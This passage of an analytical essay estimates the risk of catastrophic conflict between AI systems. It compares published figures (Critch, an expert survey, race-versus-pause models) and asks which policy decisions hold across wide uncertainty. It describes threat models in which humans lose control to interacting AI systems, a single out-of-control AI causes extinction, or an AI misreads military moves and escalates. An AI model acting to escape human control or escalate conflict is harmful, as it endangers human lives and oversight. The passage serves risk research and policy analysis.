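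Multiplying the ends of the two ranges together overstates the spread if the uncertainties are unrelated, because they are unlikely to both be extreme in the same direction. If each range is a 90 percent interval with a lognormal distribution (a bell curve on a logarithmic scale), the combined 90 percent interval is about 0.014 to 3.5 percent. But the uncertainties may well be related, since someone who thinks fear of destruction restrains governments may expect it to restrain AI systems too. That would widen the interval again.

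The factor of ten is a guess, and it may be too small. In the invented example, the AI risk was about 25 times the nuclear risk. The range shows how quickly uncertainty grows, but no one should expect it to contain the true value.

It is also unclear which single figure should represent such a range. In the lognormal version, the median is 0.22 percent a year and the mean is 0.9 percent. The highest fifth of the possible values accounts for about four fifths of the mean. Bates argues in *Dissolving AI Risk* that means are misleading when the uncertainty in a chain of conditional probabilities spans several orders of magnitude. Bates's best estimate for a catastrophe caused by out-of-control AI is 1.6 percent, but Bates prefers to show the whole distribution, in which the true risk is more likely than not below 3 percent.

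As with the false-alarm model, someone deciding how much risk to accept next year still needs the mean. A researcher might care more about how to tell whether the world is in the dangerous fifth.

### Direct estimates of conflict between AI systems

If we had a direct estimate of the probability of catastrophic conflict between AI systems, we wouldn't need to adapt one for nuclear war. Few people seem to have published such an estimate, and the closest examples mostly cover something broader or different.

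The highest estimate comes from the AI safety researcher Andrew Critch (2023), in *My May 2023 priorities for AI x-safety*. Critch estimates about a 50 percent chance of human extinction from interactions among many AI systems, some years after developers have built systems that each obey their creators and users. Critch gives a 15 to 25 percent chance of extinction from a single out-of-control AI. These are personal judgments, and the post includes no calculation to support them.

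In Critch's story, people gradually lose control of the world economy, and some combination of pollution, resource depletion and war kills them. Critch does not estimate how much of the 50 percent comes from war. If the 50 percent covers the next 50 years, the period Critch uses for humanity's overall chance of survival, it works out to 1.4 percent a year.

In *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios*, Clarke, Carlier and Schuett (2021) report the answers of 75 researchers in AI safety and governance. They asked respondents to suppose that AI had led to an existential catastrophe and to divide the probability among five scenarios and an "other" category. One scenario was a war made worse by AI. The median was between 10 and 12.5 percent for each of the five scenarios and 20 percent for "other".

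Respondents disagreed widely, even though the medians were similar. In the survey by Clarke and colleagues, every scenario received an estimate of 70 percent or more from at least one respondent. Respondents also had little confidence in their answers, with a median of 2 on a scale from 0 to 6. The war scenario covers only catastrophes caused by weapons that people used deliberately, so it leaves out conflicts that AI systems start themselves.

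The survey figures are also conditional on a catastrophe having happened. If the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 were 10 percent, and war accounted for a tenth of that, the chance of a catastrophic AI-related war would be 1 percent by 2100, or about 0.014 percent a year. That is a hundredth of the annual figure from Critch's estimate, though the two figures cover different events.

Martin's *Overview and Analysis of Transformative AI Misuse* builds on this survey and calls war the biggest threat from the misuse of AI. Martin scores each scenario from 1 to 10 on its likelihood and on its chance of causing an existential catastrophe, based on "initial intuition and judgement". The scores may help to rank scenarios, but they aren't probabilities, and nothing suggests that a scenario scored 8 is twice as likely as one scored 4. Martin considers only disasters caused mainly by human decisions.

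*Outcomes of the geopolitical singularity* estimates a 58 percent chance of existential catastrophe. It gives a two-thirds chance that the leading AI project will try to dominate the world, with a 75 percent risk of existential catastrophe if it does. It gives a one-third chance that the project will seek a balance of power instead, with a 25 percent risk. Attempts at a balance of power therefore account for only 8 of the 58 percentage points. But the author mainly expects AI to take over from humans, and gives no separate figure for AI systems fighting each other.

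Center on Long-Term Risk's *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks* gives only a relative estimate, that the worst s-risks (risks of suffering on an astronomical scale) seem much less likely than human extinction.

We can't use forecasters' track records to decide which of these figures to trust. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, except that one never gives an answer below 1 percent. Under one common scoring rule, it would take about a hundred million forecasts to be 95 percent sure that the better forecaster would score better, and under another, about a trillion. The first rule also gives an infinite penalty to anyone who gives zero probability to an event that then happens, so an unsure forecaster has good reason to give a higher estimate.

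They conclude that estimates of existential risk from AI are too unreliable to guide public policy. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) similarly states that there is no scientific way to work out the odds of AI killing off humanity. This is a good reason not to present 1.4 percent or 0.014 percent as established fact, but planning as if the risk were zero would also rely on an estimate.

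### Decisions that can survive a wide range

Some decisions are the same at every probability in the range. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) estimates the cost of a scenario in which an AI system misreads Chinese military maneuvers and both sides mobilize AI-directed forces. It draws on two estimates of the cost of a US–China conflict over Taiwan, which average $5.5 trillion and exclude the direct costs of fighting. At 0.005 percent a year, the expected loss is $275 million a year, and at 10 percent it is $550 billion. A precaution that cut the risk by a tenth would therefore be worth at least $27.5 million a year. If testing how rival systems interact before release cut the risk that much, it might well be worth more than it cost.

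A large sacrifice is harder to justify this way. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models countries that can either race to build superintelligence or pause. If the risk of catastrophe is above a certain threshold, pausing is a country's best choice even if others race. The paper estimates that risk at 15 percent, citing surveys in which 38 to 51 percent of researchers gave at least a 10 percent chance to outcomes as bad as extinction. The 15 percent doesn't follow directly from those results, but a country only needs to know whether the risk is above its threshold. A range of 0.1 to 88 percent over 20 years includes almost any threshold, so a country can't use it to decide whether to pause.

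Sometimes the risk estimate matters less than another input. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) examines when a country would gain by breaking an agreement on AI. It assumes a 10 percent chance of catastrophe without coordination and values winning the race at up to 1.5 times the value of keeping the agreement. Under these assumptions, a country would need odds of about 3 to 1 in favor of winning before cheating looked rational.

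A simple calculation gives the same answer if losing the race and catastrophe are both worth nothing. Let w be the chance of winning. Cheating is then the better choice when:

w × 0.9 × 1.5 > 1, or w > 74%

With no risk of catastrophe, the threshold for cheating falls only to a 67 percent chance of winning. But if winning were worth ten times as much as keeping the agreement, a country would cheat with just an 11 percent chance of winning. When the risk of catastrophe is below 10 percent, its exact value hardly affects the decision, so it would be more useful to find out how much governments think they would gain by winning.

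The nuclear work also has lessons for anyone who publishes an AI estimate. The Carnegie Endowment recommends giving probabilities to one significant figure at most, perhaps only to the nearest power of ten, and stating the uncertainty. It suggests that leaders ask their advisers which route to war they consider most likely, because advisers can agree on a probability for incompatible reasons. It also suggests asking players in war games to estimate the chance of escalation as they play. Researchers could try this with language models and compare the models' forecasts with their later actions.

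Better records would also help. If developers reported every serious dispute between their systems, researchers could start to estimate how often standoffs happen and how they end. If the standoffs were independent and equally dangerous, then after a hundred without a conflict, researchers could say with 95 percent confidence that the chance of conflict in each is below 3 percent. At five standoffs a year, collecting that many would take 20 years.
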